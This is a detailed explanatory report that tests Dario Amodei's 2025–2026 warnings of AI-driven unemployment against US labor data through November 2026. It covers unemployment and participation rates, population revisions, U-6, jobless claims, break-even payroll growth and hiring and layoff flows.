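# US Labor Market Data in 2026 Compared with Dario Amodei's Davos Warning of 10% Unemployment

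## What Amodei said at Davos and how it can be checked

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude. In January 2026, at the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, he said that AI could produce economic growth of 5 to 10% together with 10% unemployment. He had been warning about jobs since spring 2025. His position was odd because his company sells the technology he expects to displace people. Some critics considered the warnings hype, and others thought he misunderstood how labor markets adjust to new technology.

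US statistics now cover most of 2026, the year Amodei spoke, and the national unemployment rate was 4.0% in November. He has made several different claims, and whether that rate counts against him depends on which one is being checked.

### The interview of 20 January 2026

Amodei made the remark in a public conversation with Emma Tucker, the editor-in-chief of *The Wall Street Journal*. Chiang published a transcript in *Read With Me*. Tucker began by asking whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei said no, and gave the economy as an example. He said the "signature" of the technology would be very high growth in GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces) and "potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". Growth of 5 or 10% alongside 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", he said, but it had never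 happened before, so people assume that growth means jobs for everyone.

Taken literally, this is a very weak claim, because "logically consistent" means only that both things could be true at once. Amodei gave no probability, date or country for the combination. He sounded surer of fast growth, which he presented as where AI is going to take the world, than of unemployment, which he qualified with "potentially". News outlets mostly kept the hedge. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment* reported the figures as possible, and the news story excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026) described a future that "could" come about.

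Amodei described 10% unemployment in a growing economy, so neither a recession with 10% unemployment nor a boom with full employment would match his claim.

His reasons came mostly from software. Some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him that they no longer wrote code and instead edited what the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Anthropic had built a new product, Claude Cowork, in about a week and a half, almost entirely with that model. Amodei said that an engineer who does only 10% of the work still has a job, but he did not expect that to last forever. He thought the economy would probably have more jobs in the physical world and fewer in knowledge work, since robotics was advancing more slowly. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) singled out a scenario he called a nightmare, in which some 10 million people, 7 million of them in Silicon Valley, break away into their own economy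 that grows by as much as 50% while everyone else falls behind.

The closest thing to a deadline in the conversation was Amodei's prediction that, within a year or two, everyone would agree that governments had to act on these problems.

### The forecast that has a date

The claim that time can test dates from May 2025, when Amodei said in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The column listed technology, finance, law and consulting as white-collar fields. Amodei was already pairing growth with joblessness, describing a world in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, the budget is balanced "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

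Counted from May 2025, Amodei's range of one to five years runs from May 2026 to May 2030. By early December 2026, about seven of those 48 months had passed. He has since repeated the range without saying when the count starts. If it started in January 2026, the window would not open until January 2027. Restarting the count each time he repeats the forecast would keep pushing back the deadline, so May 2025 is the fair starting date.

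Reports have tended to blend the two statements. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (*Fortune*, 2026), Kahn wrote that Amodei repeated the entry-level forecast on stage at Davos. That forecast is not in the *Journal* interview, so he presumably made it at another session. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026) paired the growth figures with the 10–20% range from the Axios forecast, although Amodei gave 10% in the *Journal* interview. It also covers a proposal on transparency rules that Amodei did not raise with Tucker, so it may include remarks from elsewhere in Davos.

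Kahn also recalled that early in 2025 Amodei expected AI to take over as much as 90% of all coding in six to nine months. According to Kahn, this proved largely true inside Anthropic, but the share was about 20 to 40% at most other businesses. Amodei was roughly right about what AI could do but overestimated how quickly businesses would adopt it, and a forecast about jobs depends heavily on adoption.

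### His position through 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay published six days after the interview, Amodei repeats the entry-level forecast and corrects a misreading of it. Some people had thought he was saying that AI was already displacing jobs, and he agreed that it likely was not. His own starting point for the 2026 data is therefore roughly zero displacement in January. His wording had also softened slightly. Axios had written that AI could "wipe out" half of these jobs, but in the essay, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI will "disrupt" them, which may not mean eliminating them.

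Most of the essay's section on jobs explains why the job market might not recover this time as it usually does. Amodei uses farming as his example of the usual pattern. At first machines make farmers better at parts of the job, and wages rise. Then machines do most of the job, and each farmer produces far more by doing the rest. Finally machines do nearly everything, and people leave for factories and, later, offices. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms; the share is now in the low single digits, without mass unemployment. Amodei accepts this history but says he would bet "pretty strongly against" a repeat, for four reasons.

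His first reason is that AI is improving quickly. In two years it went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers. He concedes that speed alone would make the transition more painful but not permanent. His argument depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law call for similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could ordinarily try the others. A technology that affects all of them at once removes that option, and it may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. He adds that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may displace people by aptitude, which is much harder to change than a trade. Developers also keep finding and fixing their models' weaknesses, which leaves fewer of the tasks machines can't do, the kind that have kept people employed alongside earlier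 machines.

Amodei also addresses objections. Companies adopt technology slowly, which he says is why his range extends to five years even though he expects AI to be technically capable of most jobs much sooner. Manual work may offer a refuge until robots improve. He is less sure about jobs that need a human touch, but doubts there are enough of them. The last objection is comparative advantage, the principle that people can still trade profitably by doing what they are relatively least bad at, even if a machine is better at everything. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, small costs of doing business with a human could cancel the gain, and that wages might be very low anyway. Very low wages would largely not show up in the unemployment rate, since badly paid workers count as employed.

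Amodei sounded different in May, at an Anthropic event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. He drew on the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people move into the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a change of narrative.

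If each worker produces ten times as much, employment holds steady only if customers want ten times as much of the product. If demand grows only fivefold, half the workers are no longer needed. The January essay contains the same 90% example, as the middle stage of the farming story, so in May Amodei changed his emphasis more than his theory. He also qualified the argument as he made it, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system under that much strain may produce "this big disruption".

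By June, Amodei was again emphasizing the risk to jobs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI causes significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and said this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". In a footnote, he added that the pace of AI may overwhelm the Jevons effect. *Anthropic Pledges $200 Million to Research AI's Impact* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, dates the essay to 10 June. Amodei still did not make a forecast, but his worry had changed from a temporary shock to a permanent fall in the demand for labor, and the two would look alike in the data at first.

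Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, differed from Amodei, writing in July that he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). The warning was still in the news on 25 November, when Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, reported the version about entry-level jobs. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) reported on 7 December that Amodei thought risks to employment could limit how fast AI spreads in the United States, and that he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry. That report is only two sentences long and does not give the occasion for his remarks, so it is weak evidence.

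### How the government counts the unemployed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produces the official US job figures, relies on two monthly surveys. For the household survey (formally the Current Population Survey), interviewers ask roughly 60,000 households what each person aged 16 or over was doing in a particular week. Anyone who did paid work, even for an hour, counts as employed. People without a job count as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, or are waiting for an employer to call them back from a layoff. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labor force, which excludes retired people, most full-time students and people who have given up looking for work.

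The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed. The participation rate is the labor force as a percentage of the civilian population aged 16 or over, excluding people in institutions such as prisons.

Suppose a town has 1,000 such residents, of whom 576 have jobs and 24 are looking for one. The labor force is 600, the participation rate is 60% and the unemployment rate is 4%. If employers then replace 36 workers with AI, the new unemployment rate depends on what those 36 people do next.

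| | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labor force | Participation rate | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the layoffs | 576 | 24 | 400 | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| All 36 look for work | 540 | 60 | 400 | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| 18 look, 18 give up | 540 | 42 | 418 | 58.2% | 7.2% |
| All 36 give up | 540 | 24 | 436 | 56.4% | 4.3% |

The town loses the same number of jobs in each of the last three rows, but its final unemployment rate ranges from 4.3% to 10%, so the unemployment rate should be read alongside the participation rate. Participation also falls for reasons other than job loss, mainly the retirement of older workers, so it cannot be used to count hidden job losses.

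The employer survey (formally the Current Employment Statistics) asks businesses and government agencies how many people are on their payrolls. It would show 36 fewer jobs in all three cases. Unlike the household survey, it counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two payroll jobs appears twice. It excludes the self-employed. It sorts jobs by industry and doesn't collect workers' ages or occupations, which limits what it can show about entry-level office work.

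If a company stops hiring graduates, nobody loses a job, and both surveys can miss the effect on graduates' careers. A graduate who keeps applying counts as unemployed, but one who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who goes back to university and stops looking is no longer counted in the labor force.

### What 10% would mean

In November 2026, 6.9 million people were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%, which implies a labor force of about 172 million. If the rate were 10% in a labor force of that size, about 17 million people would be unemployed, some 10 million more than in November. At 20%, the top of the Axios range, the total would be more than 34 million.

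The monthly US unemployment rate has reached 10% in three episodes since the modern series began in 1948. It stood above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, with a peak of 10.8%. It reached 10.0% in October 2009, after the financial crisis. In the pandemic it jumped to 14.8% in April 2020 and stayed above 10% through July. In 1933, during the Great Depression, about a quarter of the labor force was out of work, by most estimates. The policy framework that Anthropic released with Amodei's June essay uses similar markers (Anthropic, 2026). It calls its middle scenario, with unemployment at about 10%, "recession-level disruption", and its worst scenario begins where unemployment exceeds historical peaks.

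All of these episodes began with a slump in output, which supports Amodei's point that his combination would be new. But fast growth and 10% unemployment have occurred together during recoveries. In the spring of 1983 the economy was growing at an annual rate of more than 9% while about 10% of the labor force was unemployed, and in the mid-1930s it grew very fast for several years with unemployment still far above 10%. Those people had lost their jobs in the preceding slump, and unemployment was falling. Unemployment did not climb to 10% while output was growing quickly in any of these episodes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary page that shares its title with the essay, describes this danger as growth and unemployment accelerating at the same time.

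### Four things to check

The national unemployment rate is the easiest part of the warning to track. To get from 4% in November 2026 to 10% by May 2030, it would have to rise by an average of about a seventh of a percentage point a month, which means nearly 250,000 more unemployed people every month. The actual rise might not be this steady, since the Axios column predicted that businesses would make the switch "almost overnight". A low rate in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence about 2029. In the mildest scenario in Anthropic's framework, unemployment is about 5% and the headline numbers look normal even though workers are struggling to adapt. It is reasonable to caution that normal headline numbers can hide such problems, but this also means that a normal rate can never fully contradict the company's account, so checking it requires other figures.

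The second part of Amodei's statement is about GDP growth. He did not say whether he meant growth after inflation, but he must have, because US GDP has often grown by 5% a year before inflation is taken out, even in ordinary times, and his lower figure of 5% would then be unremarkable. After inflation, growth has typically been 2 to 3% in recent years, so even 5% would be a large increase.

The government does not publish a white-collar employment category, so analysts approximate it by industry, occupation or education, and each method counts a different group of people. The white-collar part of Amodei's warning could come true with little effect on the national unemployment rate if people who left office work found jobs in the physical economy, as he suggested at Davos that some might.

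Entry-level jobs have no official count either. Most studies look at workers aged 22 to 25 or at recent college graduates, even though some beginners are older. The loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, as in the Axios forecast, would by itself add 10 million unemployed only if there were 20 million such jobs, and the entire US population aged 22 to 25 is smaller than that. For unemployment to reach 10%, AI would also have to displace many experienced workers, or the lost incomes would have to weaken the rest of the economy. The entry-level half of the forecast could therefore come true while the national rate stayed well under 10%.

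This half should also show up first. In the sequence Axios laid out, companies stop opening new positions, then stop refilling those that people leave, and only then replace existing workers. Beginners depend on new and vacated positions, so hiring of young people would weaken before layoffs rose, and well before the national rate moved. But employers hire fewer beginners for many other reasons, and none of these four measures records why a job disappeared. To separate AI's effect from other causes, researchers have to compare occupations in which AI can do much of the work with those in which it can do little.

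## The unemployment rate from January to November 2026

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.3% in January 2026 to 4.0% in November, its lowest level since January 2025, according to Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The November rate was six percentage points below the 10% Amodei spoke of at Davos.

The monthly figures below come from Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which copies them from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' database. They match the June to October figures in the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026). The Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026) also gives 4% for November.

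| Month | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4.5% | 62.5% |
| December 2025 | 4.4% | 62.4% |
| January 2026 | 4.3% | 62.1% |
| February | 4.4% | 62.0% |
| March | 4.3% | 61.9% |
| April | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| May | 4.3% | 61.8% |
| June | 4.2% | 61.5% |
| July | 4.1% | 61.4% |
| August | 4.1% | 61.6% |
| September | 4.2% | 61.8% |
| October | 4.1% | 61.9% |
| November | 4.0% | 61.8% |

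When Amodei spoke in January, unemployment had been rising for most of a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Statistical summary table* for November 2025 shows that the rate had risen about 0.4 points since February, more than sampling error would easily explain. At that pace it would have reached about 5.1% by November 2026, but it instead returned to its level at the start of 2025.

### Fewer people looking for work

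The unemployment rate can fall simply because people give up looking for work. It is the difference between the participation rate and the employed share, divided by the participation rate. The employed share is the percentage of the civilian population aged 16 or over that has a job. In November the participation rate was 61.8% and the employed share was 59.3%, so the unemployment rate was (61.8 − 59.3) ÷ 61.8, or 4.0%.

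In January, about 594 of every 1,000 people aged 16 or over had a job and 27 were unemployed. In November, about 593 had a job and 25 were unemployed. The unemployment rate fell because fewer people were looking for work, while the share with jobs hardly moved.

In November alone, the labor force shrank by 178,000, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), and the number of unemployed people fell by roughly the same amount. Elise Gould of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Marketplace that unemployment had fallen for the wrong reasons, because people had given up looking for work or had never started. She may be right, but one month's figures are weak evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics considers a one-month change in the household survey's employment count statistically significant only if it exceeds about 650,000. Labor force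 participation had also risen in each of the three months before November.

To see how much lower participation could matter, keep the employed share at 59.3% and put back the earlier participation rates.

| Participation rate used | Unemployment rate with 59.3% employed |
|---|---|
| 61.8% (November 2026) | 4.0% |
| 62.1% (January 2026) | 4.5% |
| 62.5% (November 2025, as published) | 5.1% |

The 4.5% and 5.1% figures are upper bounds. They assume that everyone missing from the labor force would be looking for work and not finding it. Restoring January's participation rate would add about 830,000 people to the labor force. Some of them have retired and don't want work. If the rest were employed at the same rate as other participants, the unemployment rate would still be about 4%.

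The 5.1% figure has another flaw, because the published participation rates for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. The household survey covers a sample, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics weights the answers to match the Census Bureau's estimates of the population by age, sex, race and Hispanic ethnicity. It adopts new estimates each January without revising the official figures for earlier months, so the estimated population can change abruptly between December and January. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Other Big Jobs Revision That Matters This Year* lists January changes of 1.12 million, −450,000 and 3.05 million people in three successive years.

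The January 2026 revision changed the total population estimate by only 231,000 people, but it substantially changed the makeup by age and sex. The new estimates have fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, who mostly do not. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), this lowered the estimated labor force by 1.4 million people and the participation rate by 0.4 points, though no one's circumstances had changed. The revision did not change the unemployment rate, so the 4.5% and 4.0% at the start and end of the table are comparable even though the participation rates are not.

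The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a rough correction, which it explains in *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects*. It multiplies each official count by two factors, one for the size of the population in that month and one for its composition. It can calculate the composition factor because it has the December 2025 results under both sets of weights. The composition factor for the labor force is about 0.9925, which lowers participation in November 2025 from 62.5% to about 62.0%. The equivalent factor for employment lowers the employed share that month from 59.6% to about 59.2%.

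About two thirds of the apparent fall in participation over the year therefore came from the revision, and the share of people with jobs was about the same in November 2026 as a year earlier, or very slightly higher. Using 62.0% in the calculation above lowers the upper bound from 5.1% to about 4.4%. These numbers are approximate because the correction assumes that the population mix was wrong by the same amount in every month since April 2020. January 2026 is a cleaner starting point.

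The same problem affects the size of the labor force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that it had shrunk by 1 million over the year. The revision alone removed 1.4 million, so on a consistent basis the labor force was slightly larger than a year earlier. Only the fall in participation of 0.2 or 0.3 points needs explaining.

### Why participation fell

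Dana Peterson, chief economist at the Conference Board, a business research group, told Marketplace that participation had been weakening for several years as baby boomers and the oldest members of Generation X retired. She also mentioned slower immigration and deportations. The economist Wolfers (2026) gives the same two causes in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, writing that labor force growth had slowed from 2% a year to about 0.5% as baby boomers aged, and that immigration then collapsed. Wolfers cites an estimate that in 2025 more people left the United States than arrived.

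Immigration probably explains much more about the size of the labor force than about the participation rate. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 66.5% of foreign-born people were in the labor force in October, compared with 61.0% of native-born people. Removing a million foreign-born people from the population would therefore lower the overall participation rate by only about 0.02 percentage points. Retirement is a better candidate for explaining the participation rate, because retirees leave the labor force but remain in the population.

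Immigration could have indirect effects too. Jasmine Tucker of the National Women's Law Center told Marketplace that more than a quarter of a million women had left the labor force since January. She blamed this partly on a shortage of childcare, a field that employs many immigrant women. Her explanation is plausible, but a change of that size in a sample survey is hard to tell from noise.

If AI were pushing people out of the labor force, they would probably show up among those who want a job but have stopped looking. The Bureau counts "discouraged workers", people who looked for work in the past year but stopped because they believe there are no jobs for them. Their number fell from 651,000 in November 2025 to 448,000 in October 2026. The wider group of everyone outside the labor force who wants a job numbered about 6.0 million in both June and October. Neither count shows a rise in people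 giving up. Even if AI were responsible for all of October's discouraged workers, counting them as unemployed would raise that month's rate only from 4.1% to 4.4%.

None of the economists Marketplace interviewed attributed the exits to AI. Joe Brusuelas, of the consulting firm RSM, said workers are scarce for demographic reasons, and companies that can't find them will use technology as a substitute. If he is right, AI could spread quickly through American businesses while unemployment stays low.

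### Underemployment and long-term unemployment

Even an hour of paid work counts as employment, so the official rate would not rise if an employer used AI to cut hours instead of jobs. The Bureau's broadest measure, U-6, covers some of these cases. It counts the unemployed, people working part time who want full-time work, and people who want a job, are available and have looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks.

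In October 2026, 7.07 million people were unemployed, 4.84 million were working part-time involuntarily, and 1.64 million were marginally attached to the labor force, meaning they wanted a job but had recently stopped looking. Dividing the sum of these groups by the labor force plus the 1.64 million gives a U-6 rate of about 7.9%. The same calculation gives about 8.7% for November 2025, but involuntary part-time work had jumped by 909,000 over the previous two months, around the government shutdown. September 2025 is a fairer comparison. U-6 was about 8.0% that month, so it had barely changed by October 2026.

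U-6, the broader unemployment rate that includes involuntary part-time workers and people marginally attached to the labor force, probably fell again in November 2026. The number of involuntary part-timers dropped by 8% that month, according to Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026). If the number of marginally attached people stayed the same, U-6 was roughly 7.5%.

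U-6 is always higher than the official rate. It was about 10% in 2015, an ordinary year with official unemployment around 5%, so a U-6 rate of 10% would not fulfill Amodei's warning. An even looser count, which treats all 6.0 million people who want a job as unemployed whether or not they searched recently, gives 7.4% for October.

The figures on long-term unemployment look less encouraging. The share of unemployed people who had been out of work for 27 weeks or more rose from 24.3% in November 2025 to 27.6% in October 2026. The number of long-term unemployed hardly changed, at 1.9 to 2.0 million, so the share rose mainly because there were fewer short-term unemployed. But that number had already grown by 397,000 in the year to December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it did not fall back in 2026. People who lose a job in this economy are unlikely to lose it in a wave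 of layoffs, but they can have a hard time finding another. AI could contribute to that by reducing the number of openings, as could anything else that makes employers reluctant to hire.

The number of unemployed people who had lost a job or finished a temporary one fell from 3.56 million in November 2025 to 3.17 million in October 2026. This group should have grown if AI were replacing experienced workers in large numbers. The number looking for their first job stayed at just under 0.8 million. First-time job seekers therefore did not benefit from the year's fall in unemployment, but a collapse in entry-level work would have caused their number to surge.

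### New claims for unemployment benefits

Data on claims for unemployment benefits are available weekly and come from actual applications rather than a survey. Many people who are laid off apply to their state for benefits, so economists use new claims as a rough measure of layoffs.

New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the week ending 28 November, the fewest since May 1969, according to the Associated Press's *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The labor force has more than doubled since 1969, so the recent figure is even lower as a share of workers. Thomas Simons of the financial firm Jefferies cautioned that seasonal adjustment is unreliable around Thanksgiving. That is a good reason to ignore the record, but claims were low all year. They never went above 230,000 in any week of 2026, and their four-week average was 194,000 in late November.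 That average has mostly ranged from 200,000 to 240,000 since the start of 2022, with a peak of 250,750 in June 2023, according to *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026).

The number of people already receiving benefits rose by 44,000 to 1.73 million in the week to 21 November, according to 金融界's *美国首次申领失业救济人数在假日周降至1960年代以来最低* (2026, in Chinese). That is about a quarter of the 6.9 million people who were unemployed. Most of the others had quit, exhausted their benefits, never applied or never qualified. A graduate who has never had a job usually can't claim, and neither can most freelancers. Low claims are therefore strong evidence against mass layoffs from any cause, but almost no evidence about hiring. In the sequence Axios described in May 2025, companies stop hiring before they start replacing people, so claims would stay low during the first stage.

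### How large an effect could go unnoticed

Because the unemployment rate comes from a sample, small changes in it may be due to chance. At the Bureau's 90% confidence level, the rate has to change by about 0.26 points over two months, or 0.28 points over a year, to be statistically significant. The monthly changes in 2026 were all well below that threshold. The fall of about 0.3 points from January to November is borderline, while the fall of about half a point since November 2025 is clearly significant. For the participation rate, the threshold over a year is about 0.4 points, so its decline since January may be due to chance.

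The unemployment rate averaged 4.3% in the first half of 2026, 4.1% from July to September and just over 4.0% in October and November. Because averaging several months reduces the error, these averages are stronger evidence of a real, gradual decline than any single month's rate.

In a labor force of about 170.5 million, 0.28 percentage points is nearly half a million people. AI could have added that many people to the unemployed over the year, with everything else constant, without a statistically significant change in the rate. A change that small can include large job losses in particular occupations. If an occupation with 2 million workers lost a tenth of its jobs and none of the 200,000 people found other work, the national rate would rise by only 0.12 points.

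The main problem is that nobody knows what unemployment would have been without AI, and a larger survey would not solve it. Immigration matters a great deal here because it affects how fast the labor force grows. Wolfers explains that because the labor force normally grows, the economy needs new jobs each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. For decades this break-even number was around 100,000 a month. Recent estimates range from slightly below zero, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, to 77,000, from the Kansas City branch.

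Employers could therefore create between 23,000 and 100,000 fewer jobs a month than they once had to without raising the unemployment rate, or roughly 300,000 to 1.2 million fewer over a year. If AI had reduced hiring by this much just as the supply of new workers dried up, the two effects would have canceled out in the unemployment rate. The 4.0% rate neither shows that this happened nor rules it out. That uncertainty is one reason economists disagreed sharply about the November report. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who called the report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job has one, and Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union, who called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring.

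An effect as large as the one Amodei described would be much easier to detect. To reach 10% by May 2030, the unemployment rate would have to rise so fast that the increase would be statistically significant within two or three months.

### The speed needed to reach 10%

To reach 10% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's range, the unemployment rate would have to rise by an average of 0.14 percentage points a month for 42 months. The table compares this pace with two recessions in which unemployment reached 10%.

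| Period | Change in the rate | Months | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1981 to November 1982 | 7.2% to 10.8% | 16 | 0.23 |
| December 2007 to October 2009 | 5.0% to 10.0% | 22 | 0.23 |
| January to November 2026 | 4.3% to 4.0% | 10 | −0.03 |
| Needed from November 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0% to 10.0% | 42 | 0.14 |

The unemployment rate would have to rise at a little over 60% of its 2007–2009 pace, but for almost twice as long. It would also have to do so in a fast-growing economy, whereas companies in both recessions cut staff because they had lost customers.

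Unemployment is below a steady path to 10%. The rate was about 4.2% when Amodei gave the interview to Axios in May 2025. If it rose steadily from there to 10% in May 2030, it would be about 6% in November 2026, two points above the actual rate. But the rise need not be steady. At the speed of 2007–2009, going from 4% to 10% would take a little over 26 months, so unemployment could stay at 4% until about March 2028 and still reach 10% by May 2030.

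## Job growth, hiring and economic output

Amodei's Davos scenario combines 10% unemployment with economic growth of 5 to 10%. The US economy reached neither in 2026, but it showed a much milder version of the same pattern. Output grew at an annual rate of nearly 3% over the first three quarters, while employers added only about 71,000 jobs a month. AI could be one reason hiring lagged output, but a shrinking labor force and heavy spending on data centers could also explain it.

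### Payroll growth and its revisions

The employer survey shows a gain of 777,000 payroll jobs from January to November 2026. Money Tracker Daily lists the current Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for the monthly changes.

| Month (2026) | Change in payroll jobs |
|---|---|
| January | +160,000 |
| February | −156,000 |
| March | +214,000 |
| April | +148,000 |
| May | +63,000 |
| June | +31,000 |
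| July | −10,000 |
| August | +186,000 |
| September | +3,000 |
| October | +144,000 |
| November | −6,000 |

Total payrolls are about 159 million and grew by roughly 0.5% in the year to November. Health care added an average of 30,000 jobs a month over the 12 months before November, according to *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026). That was nearly half of all jobs added in that period.

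These figures will change, because some employers answer the survey late and BLS revises each month's number in the next two monthly reports as more answers arrive. Once a year it also adjusts the whole series to a much fuller count of jobs. In early November BLS put September's gain at 60,000, and a month later it cut this to 3,000. The revision of 57,000 jobs was less than 0.04% of all payroll employment, but it removed nearly all of the reported gain because the monthly change is a small difference between two very large totals.

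Revisions can also go in opposite directions. In March, the published figures were a gain of 126,000 jobs for January and a loss of 92,000 for February, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Breakeven Employment Growth* (2026). BLS has since revised them to a gain of 160,000 and a loss of 156,000.

In 2025 the average revision between the first and third estimates was 53,000 jobs, up or down, according to Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), so a revision could easily turn November's loss of 6,000 into a gain. Sampling error is larger, at roughly 120,000 jobs either way for a single month. Of the three monthly losses in 2026, only February's is clearly different from zero.

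Average monthly job growth is more reliable than any single month's figure. The latest revisions lowered the estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000 jobs, but the monthly average for the year fell only from about 78,000 to 71,000.

### How many jobs the economy needs

Whether 71,000 jobs a month is weak depends on the break-even rate, the monthly gain that keeps the unemployment rate steady. If unemployment is 4% and the labor force grows by 100,000 people in a month, employers must add about 96,000 jobs to keep the rate at 4%. If the labor force instead shrinks by 50,000, employers can cut 48,000 jobs without raising the rate.

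Estimates of the current break-even rate differ widely. Most of those in the table come from Wolfers and from Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*.

| Source of estimate | Break-even jobs per month |
|---|---|
| Kansas City Fed | 77,000 |
| St. Louis Fed (March 2026) | 15,000 to 87,000 |
| Oxford Economics (August 2026) | 50,000 |
| BofA Global Research | 20,000 |
| Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute | 20,000 |
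| Federal Reserve Board staff | 5,000 |
| Dallas Fed (average for August to December 2025) | −3,000 |

The main disagreement is about immigration, which is poorly measured. The St. Louis Fed economist Alexander Bick calculated that break-even would be 87,000 jobs a month if 48,000 more people entered the country each month than left, but only 15,000 if 77,000 more left than entered. AEI's newer *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), a joint study with the Brookings Institution, projects a net outflow of 340,000 to 890,000 people in 2026, or about 28,000 to 74,000 a month. Interpolating between Bick's scenarios gives a break-even rate of roughly 17,000 to 43,000 jobs a month, in the lower part of his range.

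The 2026 data give a rough estimate of the break-even rate, the monthly job growth needed to keep the unemployment rate steady. From January to November, the unemployment rate fell from 4.3% to 4.0%. In a labor force of 170.5 million, that is about 510,000 fewer unemployed people than if the rate had stayed at 4.3%. Employers added 617,000 jobs over those ten months, so about 107,000 of them, or 11,000 a month, were needed to keep the rate steady. Rounding in the published rates alone could put the estimate anywhere between −7,000 and 28,000 a month, and sampling error widens the range further. Still, a break-even rate of 77,000 a month fits the data badly, because unemployment would then have risen slightly.

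By this standard, 71,000 new jobs a month was more than enough to keep unemployment steady. A low break-even rate also makes monthly job losses ordinary. Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026) quotes two Federal Reserve Board economists, Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, who wrote that monthly job growth was now almost as likely to be negative as positive. They expected that 2026 could include one or more months with losses as large as 100,000, even in a healthy economy.

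A low break-even rate does not rule out an effect of AI, because the rate depends partly on how many people choose to look for work. The Dallas Fed estimate comes from *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, in which Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou used immigration court records and trends in labor force participation. They found that the break-even rate fell from about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 to slightly below zero in late 2025. With participation held constant, the late-2025 figure was 30,000. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of the fall in participation came from economic conditions.

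If AI made jobs scarce and people stopped looking for them, labor force participation would fall. That would lower the break-even rate and make weak job growth look adequate. Judging by the gap between the two Dallas estimates, this could conceal a shortfall of about 33,000 jobs a month, or 400,000 a year. But the number of discouraged workers fell during 2026, so AI probably accounts for little of that gap.

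### Hiring, quitting and layoffs

Payroll growth is the difference between two much larger flows, people starting jobs and people leaving them. BLS measures both in its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which covers about 21,000 workplaces. The hiring, quit and layoff rates are percentages of total employment. The openings rate is the share of all positions, filled or vacant, that are vacant at the end of the month.

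The October 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Openings Hit 7.739 Million Ahead of Fed Meeting* (2026). The final column gives the same survey's approximate averages for 2019, the last full year before the pandemic.

| | October 2026 | Rate | Average rate in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires | 5.4 million | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| Quits | 3.3 million | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.6 million | 1.0% | 1.2% |
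| Openings | 7.7 million | 4.6% | 4.5% |

The hiring and layoff rates were the same in September, and *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) describes layoffs as near historic lows. Economists call this a "low hire, low fire" market. Employers keep the workers they have and hire few new ones, and workers stay in their jobs because they doubt they can find better ones.

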